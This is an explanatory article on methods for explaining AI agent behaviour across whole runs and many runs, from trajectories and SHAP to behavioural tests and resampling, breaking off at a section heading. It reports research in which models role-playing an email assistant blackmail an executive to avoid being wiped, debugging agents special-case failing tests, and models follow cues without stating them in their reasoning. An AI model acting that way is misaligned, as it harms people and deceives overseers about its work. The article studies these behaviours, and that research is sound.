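# Explaining the behaviour of tool-using AI agents across whole runs, many runs and time

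## Runs, trajectories, and local and global explanation

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly reading its situation, reasoning about it and calling tools, which are software functions that search a database, run code or send a message. Most agents write out some reasoning before each tool call, so a person can usually find a plausible reason for any single call. These reasons are not enough to establish how the agent tends to behave over a whole task, hundreds of tasks or months of use. Researchers have begun to study this as a separate subject, using methods partly from older work on explaining machine-learning models and partly from social science.

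### What an agent does

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three modules. Perception prepares the input, reasoning uses the language model to interpret it and decide what to do, and action carries out the decision through tools or other external systems. The result becomes new input, and the loop repeats. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, prompts, memory and logging.

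Airline booking is a convenient example because a public benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, already includes it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets the airline's written rules and thirteen tools, six of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer. In one case, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The rules forbid this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

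In the fictional run below, a customer has a basic economy seat from Philadelphia to New York's LaGuardia airport on 16 May and wants to fly on 17 May instead. The tools and fares come from the benchmark.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Find out what the customer holds | `get_reservation_details` | Basic economy, Philadelphia to LaGuardia, 16 May |
| 1 | Look for seats on the new date | `search_direct_flight` | 17 May: basic economy $76, economy $189, business $498 |
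| 2 | Compare the fares; the rules forbid a change to this ticket | Message offering to cancel and rebook at $76 | The customer agrees |
| 3 | Free the old booking first | `cancel_reservation` | Confirmation of the cancellation |
| 4 | Book the agreed seat | `book_reservation` | Confirmation of the new booking |
| 5 | Report the result | Closing message | The customer ends the conversation |

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write such a sequence as a trajectory, (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, ..., sT), where s is the agent's internal state at a step, a is the action it takes (tool calls included) and o is the observation it receives. In the example, a0 is the reservation lookup and o0 is the record that comes back. The state s0 holds the instructions, the airline's rules and the customer's request; s1 adds the reservation record, and so on up to s6, where the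 run ends. For a language-model agent, the state is roughly the text the model is given and any memory the harness keeps.

The airline's database also has a state, which the agent can access only through the tools. The agent's text can stop matching that state. If the text still placed the customer on the 16 May flight after step 4, all the agent's later actions could follow sensibly from a false premise.

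### One agent, many runs

A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from start to finish. The whole table is a run, and each row is a step. The trace is the stored record of the run, and it may be incomplete. For example, if a harness logged tool calls but not reasoning, the trace would be missing the reasoning column.

The agent's policy is its probabilities of taking each action in each state. (Yao and colleagues also use "policy" in an unrelated sense, for the airline's written rules.) We don't see the policy directly, only runs, each of which is a sample from it. The probability of a whole trajectory from a given starting state is found by multiplying two probabilities for every step, the policy's probability of taking the action in that state and the probability that the environment then returns that particular observation. A small difference early on changes the state, and with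 it the probabilities at every later step.

The same agent can behave differently when it repeats a task. In τ-bench, each repeat run starts from the same customer instructions and the same database, and the database tools respond identically to identical calls. Runs differ only because the two language models, the agent and the simulated customer, sample their text. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero for the agent and one for the customer, so most of the variation presumably came from the customer's phrasing. In a live booking system, seats would also sell out and fares would change between runs.

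GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at tasks in the benchmark's other domain, customer service for a shop. Its chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was under 25%. That chance would have been 61% if each task had gone the same way every time, and about 2% if every attempt had independently had a 61% chance of success. So the agent was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, a difference the average doesn't show.

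These scores are out of date. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% on the 50 airline tasks, where GPT-4o had scored 35%. It lists o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at 18% to 22% with a general-purpose harness, depending on the reasoning setting. Chaduvula and colleagues report 56% for o4-mini on 50 airline tasks with a tool-calling agent made for the benchmark. Neither paper was designed for this comparison, and other settings may differ, but a gap of that size is a good reason to count the harness as part of the agent.

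Any claim about how an agent tends to behave therefore needs a defined population of runs. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses 50 airline tasks, each with 4 simulated customer personas, which makes 200 runs for every configuration of the agent, with a limit of 100 turns per run. Yao and colleagues stopped their agents after 30 actions, so their runs contain no evidence about what the agents would do at the sixtieth. Someone who reports that a booking agent cancels before checking for seats in 5% of runs has to specify the tasks, customers, harness and limit.

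The outcome of a run does not show how the agent reached it. Both airline set-ups judge success by comparing the final database with the expected one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a successful score does not guarantee proper conduct, since an agent might make a change without the user's explicit confirmation. An agent that skipped step 2 in the table and cancelled immediately would leave the same database.

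### Local and global explanation before agents

The distinction between explaining one output and explaining a whole model is older than language-model agents. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) ties it to two kinds of trust. Local explanations support trusting a single prediction enough to act on it, and global explanations support trusting a model enough to deploy it. Researchers developed the classic methods between 2001 and 2019 for models that turn one input into one output, such as a text classifier or a medical risk score.

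Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction from any model that one can query. For a text classifier, it makes many copies of a document with some words missing and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting how many words the linear model can use. The result is a short list of words with positive or negative weights, valid for that document and close variants of it.

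Their best illustration is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation of a single post could only raise the suspicion that the classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset, and confirming it took a count over the training set.

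Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that an explanation can be faithful near one example and wrong about the model elsewhere, because features that matter locally may not matter globally. To address this, they added a second procedure, SP-LIME, which selects a small, representative and non-redundant set from many explained predictions for a person to inspect.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP. It takes a model, one input and some data to average over, and calculates how much each feature of the input contributes to the prediction. The model's output equals φ0 + φ1 + ... + φM, where φ0 is the average prediction and φ1 to φM are the contributions of the M features. For example, if a model predicts a 20% chance of cancellation on average and 30% for one booking, SHAP might attribute +15 percentage points to the type of fare and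 −5 to the short notice.

A feature's effect can depend on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages the effect over every order in which the features could be revealed. Game theorists had already devised this average, called the Shapley value, for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive attribution with three properties: the contributions sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when its effect on the model grows. Exact computation is slow because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, and much of their paper is about approximations.

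SHAP values for one prediction are a local explanation. To learn about the whole model, one can compute them for every row of a dataset and combine the results. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) distinguishes importance for a single prediction from importance over an entire dataset, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) applies this approach to three medical datasets to describe whole models. The usual summary ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's contributions regardless of sign. Ignoring the signs stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling but loses the direction of the effect.

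Partial dependence plots, introduced in Friedman's *Greedy function approximation* (2001), are older still and start from the whole model. The method takes a model, a dataset and one or two features of interest. It sets the chosen feature to the same value in every row, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other values gives a curve of the average prediction against the feature. Averaging can hide opposite effects in different rows. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) gives an example where the curve suggests that a feature has no meaningful association with the prediction on average, and proposes drawing a separate curve for each row to keep such effects visible.

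In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, researchers already seek to explain behaviour over time. A policy summary is a short account of a trained agent's behaviour, produced from the agent and recordings of its episodes (the field's word for runs). It might show a few informative situations with the agent's action in each, or give a few rules that approximate the agent's choices. It is meant to let a person predict what the agent will do in situations the summary doesn't include.

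In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement-learning agents much as a zoologist studies animals. They objected that researchers mostly compare reward curves, which offer little insight into how an agent solves a task. They trained agents to survive in a simulated arena with food, water and predators, and logged the actions and surroundings at every time step. The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. A regression over these choices showed that the agents preferred patches where they had eaten less often before, while nearness to water made no difference. This is a global explanation in the sense that matters for tool-using agents, because it describes a tendency across many episodes that can't be seen in any single move.

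### Turning traces into data

A program can easily count eating and drinking in a simulated arena, but a booking agent's run is mostly text, so somebody has to read it and label each action.

A rubric is a written criterion that a reader uses to mark whether a run shows a behaviour. For the booking agent, one rubric might be that it obtained the customer's explicit consent before changing a reservation.

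A codebook is a fixed list of behaviour categories with rules for assigning them. Social scientists commonly use codebooks to analyse interviews. A codebook for the booking run might have categories for looking up, comparing, asking the customer and changing a record, with a rule for steps that fit two categories.

A judge is a language model that reads traces and applies a rubric or codebook to them. Chaduvula and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge with six rubrics, including correct tool use and recovery from errors, without telling it whether each run had succeeded.

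The need for such instruments grew as runs got longer. Zhu and colleagues write that early coding assistants responded to a pasted snippet within a single interaction, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can move through an entire codebase, edit several files and execute code. When a run was one question and one reply, explaining the output covered most of what there was to explain. By 2026, *The First Workshop on Interpreting Agent Behavior* (IAB) was describing commercial agents that run for hours or even days and leave thousands of log entries, too many for people to read. The organisers object that researchers mostly use these records to find out whether an agent succeeded.

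Two workshops on agent behaviour are scheduled for 2026. The *Agent Behavior Workshop @ COLM 2026* is on 9 October in San Francisco, at the Conference on Language Modeling. Its organisers asked for evaluations that go beyond task success, for instance by intervening on agents. *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)* is on 11 December in Sydney, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to its NeurIPS page, it covers what agents do, what people do in response and how the two work together. Its organisers want to bring in methods from social science, such as grounded theory, in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand.

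Two new workshops suggest that a field is forming but do not show that it is established. IAB's organisers write that the field "still lacks the vocabulary, methods, and tools" to describe agent behaviour at scale.

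## Why explanations of single steps do not explain an agent's behaviour

Four claims support studying whole runs and populations of runs. First, an agent carries state from step to step, so explaining each step correctly may not explain the run. Second, a run is one sample from a policy. Third, rates, biases and sensitivities are not properties of any single run. Fourth, an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. These claims rest on different evidence, so a reader could accept one and doubt the rest.

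### Errors travel in the state

Suppose the booking agent misreads a search result at step 1 and notes that a $76 seat is free on 17 May, when the seat is on 18 May. It offers the customer that seat, the customer agrees, the agent cancels the old booking, and the new booking fails at step 4. The agent cancelled the old booking because the customer had agreed to a new flight. That explanation is correct, but it doesn't explain why the customer now has no ticket. To explain that, one has to connect the misreading at step 1 to the failure at step 4 through the false note that stayed in the agent's text.

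Zhu and colleagues describe the same pattern over more steps. In their illustrative example, a perception error at step t narrows the agent's reasoning at t+2, affects its choice of tool at t+4 and appears as a failure at t+7. They do not support the example with a measured case.

Someone who knew the agent's policy in every state, and the environment's response to every action, could calculate how likely any run was. Explanations of the steps in a run contain far less information, because they cover only the states the agent reached. Even with a rule for combining them, they are not enough to explain the run. To find out whether the misreading mattered, we need to know what the agent would have done with the right date in its notes, and it was never in that state.

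Zhu and colleagues add that, in practice, explanations of different components are hard to compare because they come in different units. A saliency map marks pixels, attention weights mark words, and an execution log lists actions. There is no common scale for deciding whether a failure came from looking at the wrong part of a screen or from picking the wrong tool.

They also argue against using SHAP to divide credit among an agent's modules. SHAP needs a performance score for every subset of modules, and an agent without its perception module has no meaningful score, because all the later modules depend on perception's output. This seems correct for modules, but SHAP can still be used for the input features of a single prediction.

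Their broadest claim is that system-level behaviour "cannot be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations". Their examples show only that step explanations fall short in practice, but that is enough to support the case for analysing runs.

Zhu and colleagues want methods that trace causes across steps, follow an error through time and separate the overlapping requests that a deployed system handles. They would judge explanations by whether people can use them to predict, prevent and diagnose failures, and they want regulators to require accounts of decision sequences as well as individual choices. In *From Models to Systems*, a survey of explanation methods, Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) similarly ask for explanations of which tools a system uses, how it uses them, and how the traces of external execution causally influence its behaviour.

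Both proposals expand what must be explained from the model alone to the model and its tools. But even if we could fully explain why one booking run failed, we would still not know how often the agent fails that way.

### One run is one sample

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little one sample can reveal. When asked to explain a script, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers returned by the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The researchers sampled 30 responses to the same prompt and found the error in 26. They then renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, sampled another 30, and found it in one. The original names had evidently misled the model. Someone with a single response to each prompt could not have distinguished this effect from luck, and would have had a 4 in 30 chance of seeing no error with the original prompt.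 Gemma was answering a question here, not using tools, but an agent's run contains many such samples.

Even without randomness, a single run would show only what the agent does in the few states it passes through. If the agent always chose its most likely action and its tools always replied identically, repeating a task would add nothing. Repeats help account for randomness, but a varied set of tasks is needed to see how the agent behaves in a wider range of states.

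Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, accept that a cautious engineer will read a small sample of trajectories. They call this good practice but insufficient, because it is unreliable, unsystematic and prone to confirmation bias. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, a random sample of ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

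One run can still settle some questions. If an agent cancels a booking without consent even once, we know that it can happen.

### A bias that no single run contains

In this constructed example, a customer wants to fly on 17 May and lets a booking agent choose the flight. The search tool returns four direct flights with fares a few dollars apart. Each has one advantage, and none is clearly best. The harness shuffles the list before the agent sees it, and the agent does the task 1,000 times, with each flight at the top of the list in 250 runs.

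| Flight | Reason the agent gives for booking it | Booked when first in the list | Booked when lower in the list | Booked in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowest fare | 200 of 250 | 50 of 750 | 250 of 1,000 |
| B | Earliest arrival | 200 of 250 | 50 of 750 | 250 of 1,000 |
| C | Same departure time as the old flight | 200 of 250 | 50 of 750 | 250 of 1,000 |
| D | Shortest time in the air | 200 of 250 | 50 of 750 | 250 of 1,000 |

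Every reason in the table is true of the flight concerned and sensible on its own. Yet the agent took the first option in 800 of the 1,000 runs. If order had made no difference, it would have done so in about 250, with chance variation of roughly 14 either way. Moving a flight from lower in the list to the top raises its chance of being booked from about 7% to 80%.

Even a careful reading of one of these runs would not reveal the habit, because the run contains only one order of the list. The habit might also be harmless for a long time. While the airline lists its cheapest flights first, an agent that takes the first option looks like an agent that looks for bargains, but customers will pay more if the airline starts to put its most profitable flights first.

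Shopping agents show real effects of this kind. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They prompted the agent to explain its criteria, and how well each product met them, before buying anything. They generated 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, shuffling the products' positions and randomly varying prices, ratings and promotional tags. They then fitted a statistical model to the agent's choices to separate the effect of position from those of the other attributes.

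All three models in the study favoured the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product in the top row an estimated 3.4 times as often as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models differed in which columns they preferred, with GPT-4.1 leaning strongly towards the first and Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle two. Telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. These models are now old, and the exact ratios probably don't hold for their successors. Even within the study, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

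Summarising many runs the wrong way can also hide a bias. The last column of the table looks even because every flight was at the top equally often. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn about this in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. In their experiments, a model chooses between two matched products, one of which carries a sales line such as "Only a few left in stock". They put each product first equally often, so a model that always took the first option would choose the product with the sales line in exactly half of the trials, which would look like indifference to the line. They check separately for a preference for the first option, and they left Llama-3.1-8B out of their comparisons between models because position drove its choices.

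### What a score can and cannot identify

Cherep and colleagues argue that outcome scores are not enough to show whether an agent works, and that its habits also matter. Their argument is about identification, a term from statistics for whether the available data can determine the quantity one wants to know.

Let π be an agent's policy and M(π) its score on some metric, such as the share of tasks it completes. Let φ(π) be a property we care about, such as robustness or decision strategy. Suppose there are two policies, πA and πB, with the same score but different properties:

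M(πA) = M(πB), but φ(πA) ≠ φ(πB).

Then the score M does not identify the property φ. No formula can recover φ from M, because it would have to give two different answers for the same score.

Their main example is a pair of debugging agents that are each asked to fix a bug. An agent scores 1 if its modified code passes all the provided tests and 0 otherwise. Agent A writes special cases for the inputs that failed, while Agent B works out what broader class of bug is responsible and repairs the algorithm. Both score 1. Suppose the code calculates the number of days in a month and fails a test for February 2024. Agent A could add a line that returns 29 for that month, and Agent B could add the leap-year rule. Both fixes would pass the test, but Agent A's code would still give the wrong answer for February 2028.

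Cherep and colleagues propose adding a behavioural test, a function B(π) calculated from the agent's trajectories. Whenever φ differs, B(π) must differ too. For the debugging agents, B(π) might use the size of the code changes, the complexity of the control structures or the level of abstraction.

A hidden test for February 2028 would separate the two agents on outcome alone, but whoever adds that test already suspects special-casing. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is visible in the finished code, and they accept outcome scores where the metric identifies the property of interest. But in reply to proposals for scoring several objectives at once, they argue that turning a property into an objective presumes that somebody has already identified it and worked out how to measure it.

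Agents can also behave differently and still get the same outcome. In another of their examples, two customer-service agents both get a "satisfied" rating, although one asks clarifying questions and works towards a solution while the other immediately offers compensation, such as a full refund. For this case, they suggest measuring how conversation length changes with the difficulty of the complaint, since an agent that treats every complaint alike is probably following a script.

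The argument is valid, but its paired agents are stylised, and it shows only that agents with equal scores can have different policies, not how often this happens. The requirement that B differ whenever φ differs is also demanding, because two agents with equal B must then have equal φ, and no finite set of trajectories can guarantee that. A difference in B does not prove a difference in φ either, because two sound repairs can differ in length.

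The same reasoning applies to explanations of steps. A second booking agent might weigh the four flights on their merits and, in one run, book flight A for its low fare. When flight A is at the top of the list, the biased agent also books it and gives the same reason. Since two agents with different policies can give the same explanation, the explanation doesn't identify the bias.

In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) try to define what an explanation of behaviour in reinforcement learning should be about. They define a behaviour measure as any function m: Π → ℝ, where Π is the set of possible policies. The function assigns each policy a number, which is larger the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. They want the definition to capture four properties: a behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and concerns a limited range of situations.

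They pool three surveys of their field and count 105 papers on explaining single actions, 11 on trajectories and 192 on whole policies. They consider the first two targets too narrow for explaining behaviour and the third too broad, because a policy includes everything an agent does. Their best example is a music recommender that works well but plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. They write that "there is nothing to explain" at the level of a single action, because the song itself is fine and only its frequency is odd.

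For the booking agent, the measure would be

m(π) = the average of π(first option | o) over a fixed set D of observations o,

where D contains search results in many shuffled orders and π(first option | o) is the probability that the agent books the top flight on seeing o. In the example, m(π) is 0.8. A sensitivity is a difference between two such probabilities, for instance the probability of booking flight A when it is at the top minus the probability when it is third.

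Cherep and colleagues calculate B from what agents did in their runs. Rachum and colleagues calculate m from action probabilities on observations chosen in advance, so their measures need no new runs and ignore an action's consequences. Their version shows that a bias is a property of the policy, so the phrase "only across runs" in the argument for population-level analysis is imprecise. When we can't read off the probabilities, we usually estimate the bias from runs.

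Reading them off a language model is awkward because the model can express one decision in countless ways. *BXRL* gives an example in which sycophancy is measured by the probability of the sentence "You're right to push back", but a model could easily be sycophantic without using those words. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that choosing D is also difficult. A measure of overtaking based on what a driver does 20 metres behind another car gives a misleadingly low value to a driver who pulls out at 10 metres. Behaviours that take several actions, as many of a booking agent's do, need more elaborate measures than the ones they demonstrate. They also don't implement an explanation method, but they provide a precise question, such as why m is 0.8, that other methods could be used to answer.

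### Stated reasons and actual influences

Every reason in the shuffled-list example was true of the flight, but it may not have influenced the agent. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the output.

The common test is to plant a cue, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the cue when its answer follows it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites earlier tests in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue only 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 25%. In a keyword analysis of open-weight reasoning models, Young found acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their answers. Keyword matching is crude, but the gap suggests that a trace that stores only an agent's messages may omit influences that its reasoning would have shown.

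Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, provide the evidence closest to tool use. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which a person's preferences might sway the answer, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt included a cue about the user's own leaning, for example in a profile or an email chain. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Two quantities matter here:

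- The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of cued responses whose answer takes the preferred side.
- The verbalised commitment rate (VCR) is the share of those cue-following answers whose reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer.

The unverbalised adoption rate is the share of all cued responses that follow the cue without recording the decision, which equals CFR × (1 − VCR). For example, if a model follows the cue in 50 of 100 cued responses and records the decision in 30 of those 50, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

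Across all the models combined, answers followed the cue 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and their rate of following the cue without saying so was 0.03 to 0.21 higher. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four.

One limitation of these results is that Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call in advance, so the models never chose to make it. The measure also shows only whether the reasoning reports a decision, not whether the reasoning produced the answer. A second judge model reproduced the main pattern but found more reported decisions for every model, so the absolute rates depend on the judge.

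An agent's stated reasoning can affect what it does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a direct test with two small Qwen models acting as agents that may move a file only if it is unlocked. With their own reasoning, the agents were never observed moving the locked file. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for a version of the history in which the file was unlocked, the agents moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and 41 of 104. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in text-based grid worlds. When the researchers transplanted partial reasoning from another decision and forced the agent to act, the action followed the transplanted text. However, changes in the agent's individual beliefs during reasoning did not consistently explain shifts in its preferred action.

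*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates the step from reasoning to decision from the step from decision to action. Agents playing poker wrote out their reasoning, stated a decision and then acted. When they put the decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When a simple program guessed the decision from free text, the apparent rate of contradiction was 22% to 26% for the two models where the comparison was possible, mostly because the program mistook options that the agent had mentioned and rejected for its decision. Some reports of unfaithfulness may therefore be measurement errors.

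The actual gap was between the model's reasoning and its decisions. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42%, restated a rule that implied raising above about 22%, and then called. A reader can spot that contradiction in a single step, but only the whole collection shows that 99.5% of the 218 such misapplications were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut the misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

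These findings are compatible, because reasoning can determine an action and still omit what shaped the reasoning. In the shuffled-list example, the top position may draw the agent's attention to flight A, and the agent then writes about the low fare and acts on what it wrote. In that case, replacing the text would change the booking even though the text never mentions the position. Studying many runs would still be useful if the written reasoning were faithful, because an agent that honestly wrote "I took the first acceptable flight" would not be telling us that it does so 80% of the time.

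### Could the model's internals explain the policy?

A language model's parameters, together with its harness, determine the agent's policy. So if we understood the parameters completely, we could in principle calculate any behaviour measure without observing any runs. Cherep and colleagues regard research on model internals as complementary to behavioural tests. They think it can support strong causal claims about what happens inside a system, but that its findings are hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. They suggest using behavioural tests to find a pattern, then studying the internals to investigate how the model produces it.

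To test current tools, Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model a transcript of a target model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change that behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that translate the target model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into readable descriptions. None of the tools improved predictions over the transcript alone, for either of the two target models. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them. Okcu and colleagues also found that editing activations during an agent's reasoning gave only limited control over its action.

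This evidence covers only present tools, so it doesn't show a limit on what is possible. The same kinds of tools helped in earlier studies of models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them, because an intervention could have come close to running the experiment itself. Most of their material was ordinary chat, with a small share of agent transcripts. They established the right answers by sampling responses before and after each edit. An explanation drawn from a model's internals still has to agree with what the model does over many samples. For an agent, the explanation also has to be combined with whatever the agent's tools return, which isn't in the parameters.

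### From the population back to one run

We can know how an agent tends to behave without knowing what went wrong in a particular case. Suppose a customer of the constructed booking agent complains that it booked flight D, which was at the top of the list, when flight A cost less. The agent books a flight in 80 of 100 runs when it is at the top and in about 7 of 100 when it is lower down. So in up to about 7 of those 80 runs, the agent might have booked flight D wherever it was listed, and we cannot tell from these rates whether this customer's run was one of them.

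The flight's position in the list may also be irrelevant to the complaint. The agent may have misread the fare, or the customer may have asked for the shortest flight in a message that the summary leaves out. To find out, someone has to open the trace of that run, go back to the step where the agent saw the list, change one thing and let the agent continue.

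## Finding which step changed the outcome of a run

Suppose the customer who complained about flight D had also asked for the shortest possible flight. To find out whether the flight's position mattered, we return to the point where the agent saw the list and let it continue 100 times. Then we move flight D from first place to third and let the agent continue from the same point another 100 times. If it books flight D in 95 of the first 100 continuations and 93 of the second, the position made little difference. The agent has a habit of taking the first option, but in this run the customer's request mattered more.

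### Cutting a run and letting it continue

Researchers call this procedure resampling. It can also measure the effect of something the agent did itself:

1. Cut the run just before the step and let the agent continue to the end 100 times. It writes a new version of the step each time.
2. Cut the run just after the step, so that the original version stays, and let the agent continue another 100 times.
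3. Compare the two sets of outcomes.

Suppose we continue the run in which the booking agent misread an 18 May seat as a 17 May seat. Of 100 continuations that keep the misreading, 10 succeed. In another 100, the agent reads the search result afresh. It repeats the mistake in 30, of which 3 succeed, and reads the date correctly in 70, of which 56 succeed. The success rate after a fresh reading is 59%, but this includes the repeated mistakes. It is more informative to compare the 10% success rate with the misreading to the 80% rate (56 of 70) without it.

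The result is a change in probability, so it shows only that this particular run would probably have succeeded with the right date, not that it certainly would have. It is also imprecise, because the success rates of two sets of 100 continuations can easily differ by 10 percentage points through chance alone.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to the sentences in a model's written reasoning, with 100 continuations per sentence. They define the importance of a sentence Sᵢ as

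importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ],

where A is the final answer when the sentence stays, A′ is the final answer when the model writes a replacement Tᵢ, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the replacement differs in meaning. They judge this with a numerical measure of similarity, and count a replacement as different if it scores below the median for their data, about 0.8. This filter does the same job as setting aside the 30 repeated mistakes in the booking example.

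D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It equals Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), summed over the possible outcomes x, and is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. For the misreading, it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36. The measure works for any number of different answers, but it does not show whether a step helped or harmed.

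Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult maths questions that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each question, averaging 144 sentences per solution. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that turned back to an earlier point, were more important than those that recalled facts or did calculations. A smaller model showed a similar pattern.

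An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranked the calculations as most important instead. But if a calculation follows almost inevitably from a plan, the model made the choice when it wrote the plan.

One of the questions asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially pursued the wrong answer, 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately did not reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

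Two further methods, based on the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text), agreed only loosely with resampling, with average rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.20. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning. This could be a common problem for tool-using agents, which often have an obvious next step. For example, a booking agent will nearly always look up the reservation first, so resampling provides little evidence of what would happen if it didn't.

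### Removing an idea that comes back

Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can write it again two sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this with two measures, one of which is resilience, the number of times one has to resample before a sentence's content stops reappearing. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from that match's position, repeating until no match is similar enough.

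The second measure is the sentence's effect once its content is completely absent:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

The only change from the earlier formula is that no later sentence may resemble the original either.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario from earlier research in which models resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex reads that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m., that only the technology chief can stop this, and that he is having an affair. They collected 20 responses containing blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 continuations per sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

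Many of the models' reasoning traces contain sentences that seem to state a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival". These sentences had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their effect, measured as a divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

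Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation influences the models, since a model's text can differ from its internal processes. The experiment is also limited because removing the sentence leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, where they can still influence the model. It therefore tests whether stating the motive matters, and testing the effect of the threat itself would require changing the emails.

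The effect measure also selects continuations by what happens later in them, which can bias the comparison. If the model never writes anything like "threaten to expose the affair" in a continuation, it probably doesn't blackmail anybody there, whatever the reason. This probably inflates the figures for both planning sentences and self-preservation, which makes the low value for self-preservation more convincing.

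The study also found that the source of a replacement matters. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts to see whether they would deter blackmail. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning traces mostly had effects near zero. Sentences that the model itself had produced from the same point had larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated blackmail. So to find out what would have happened had an agent acted differently, it is better to use an alternative that the agent might actually have chosen.

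### Restoring the environment after a tool call

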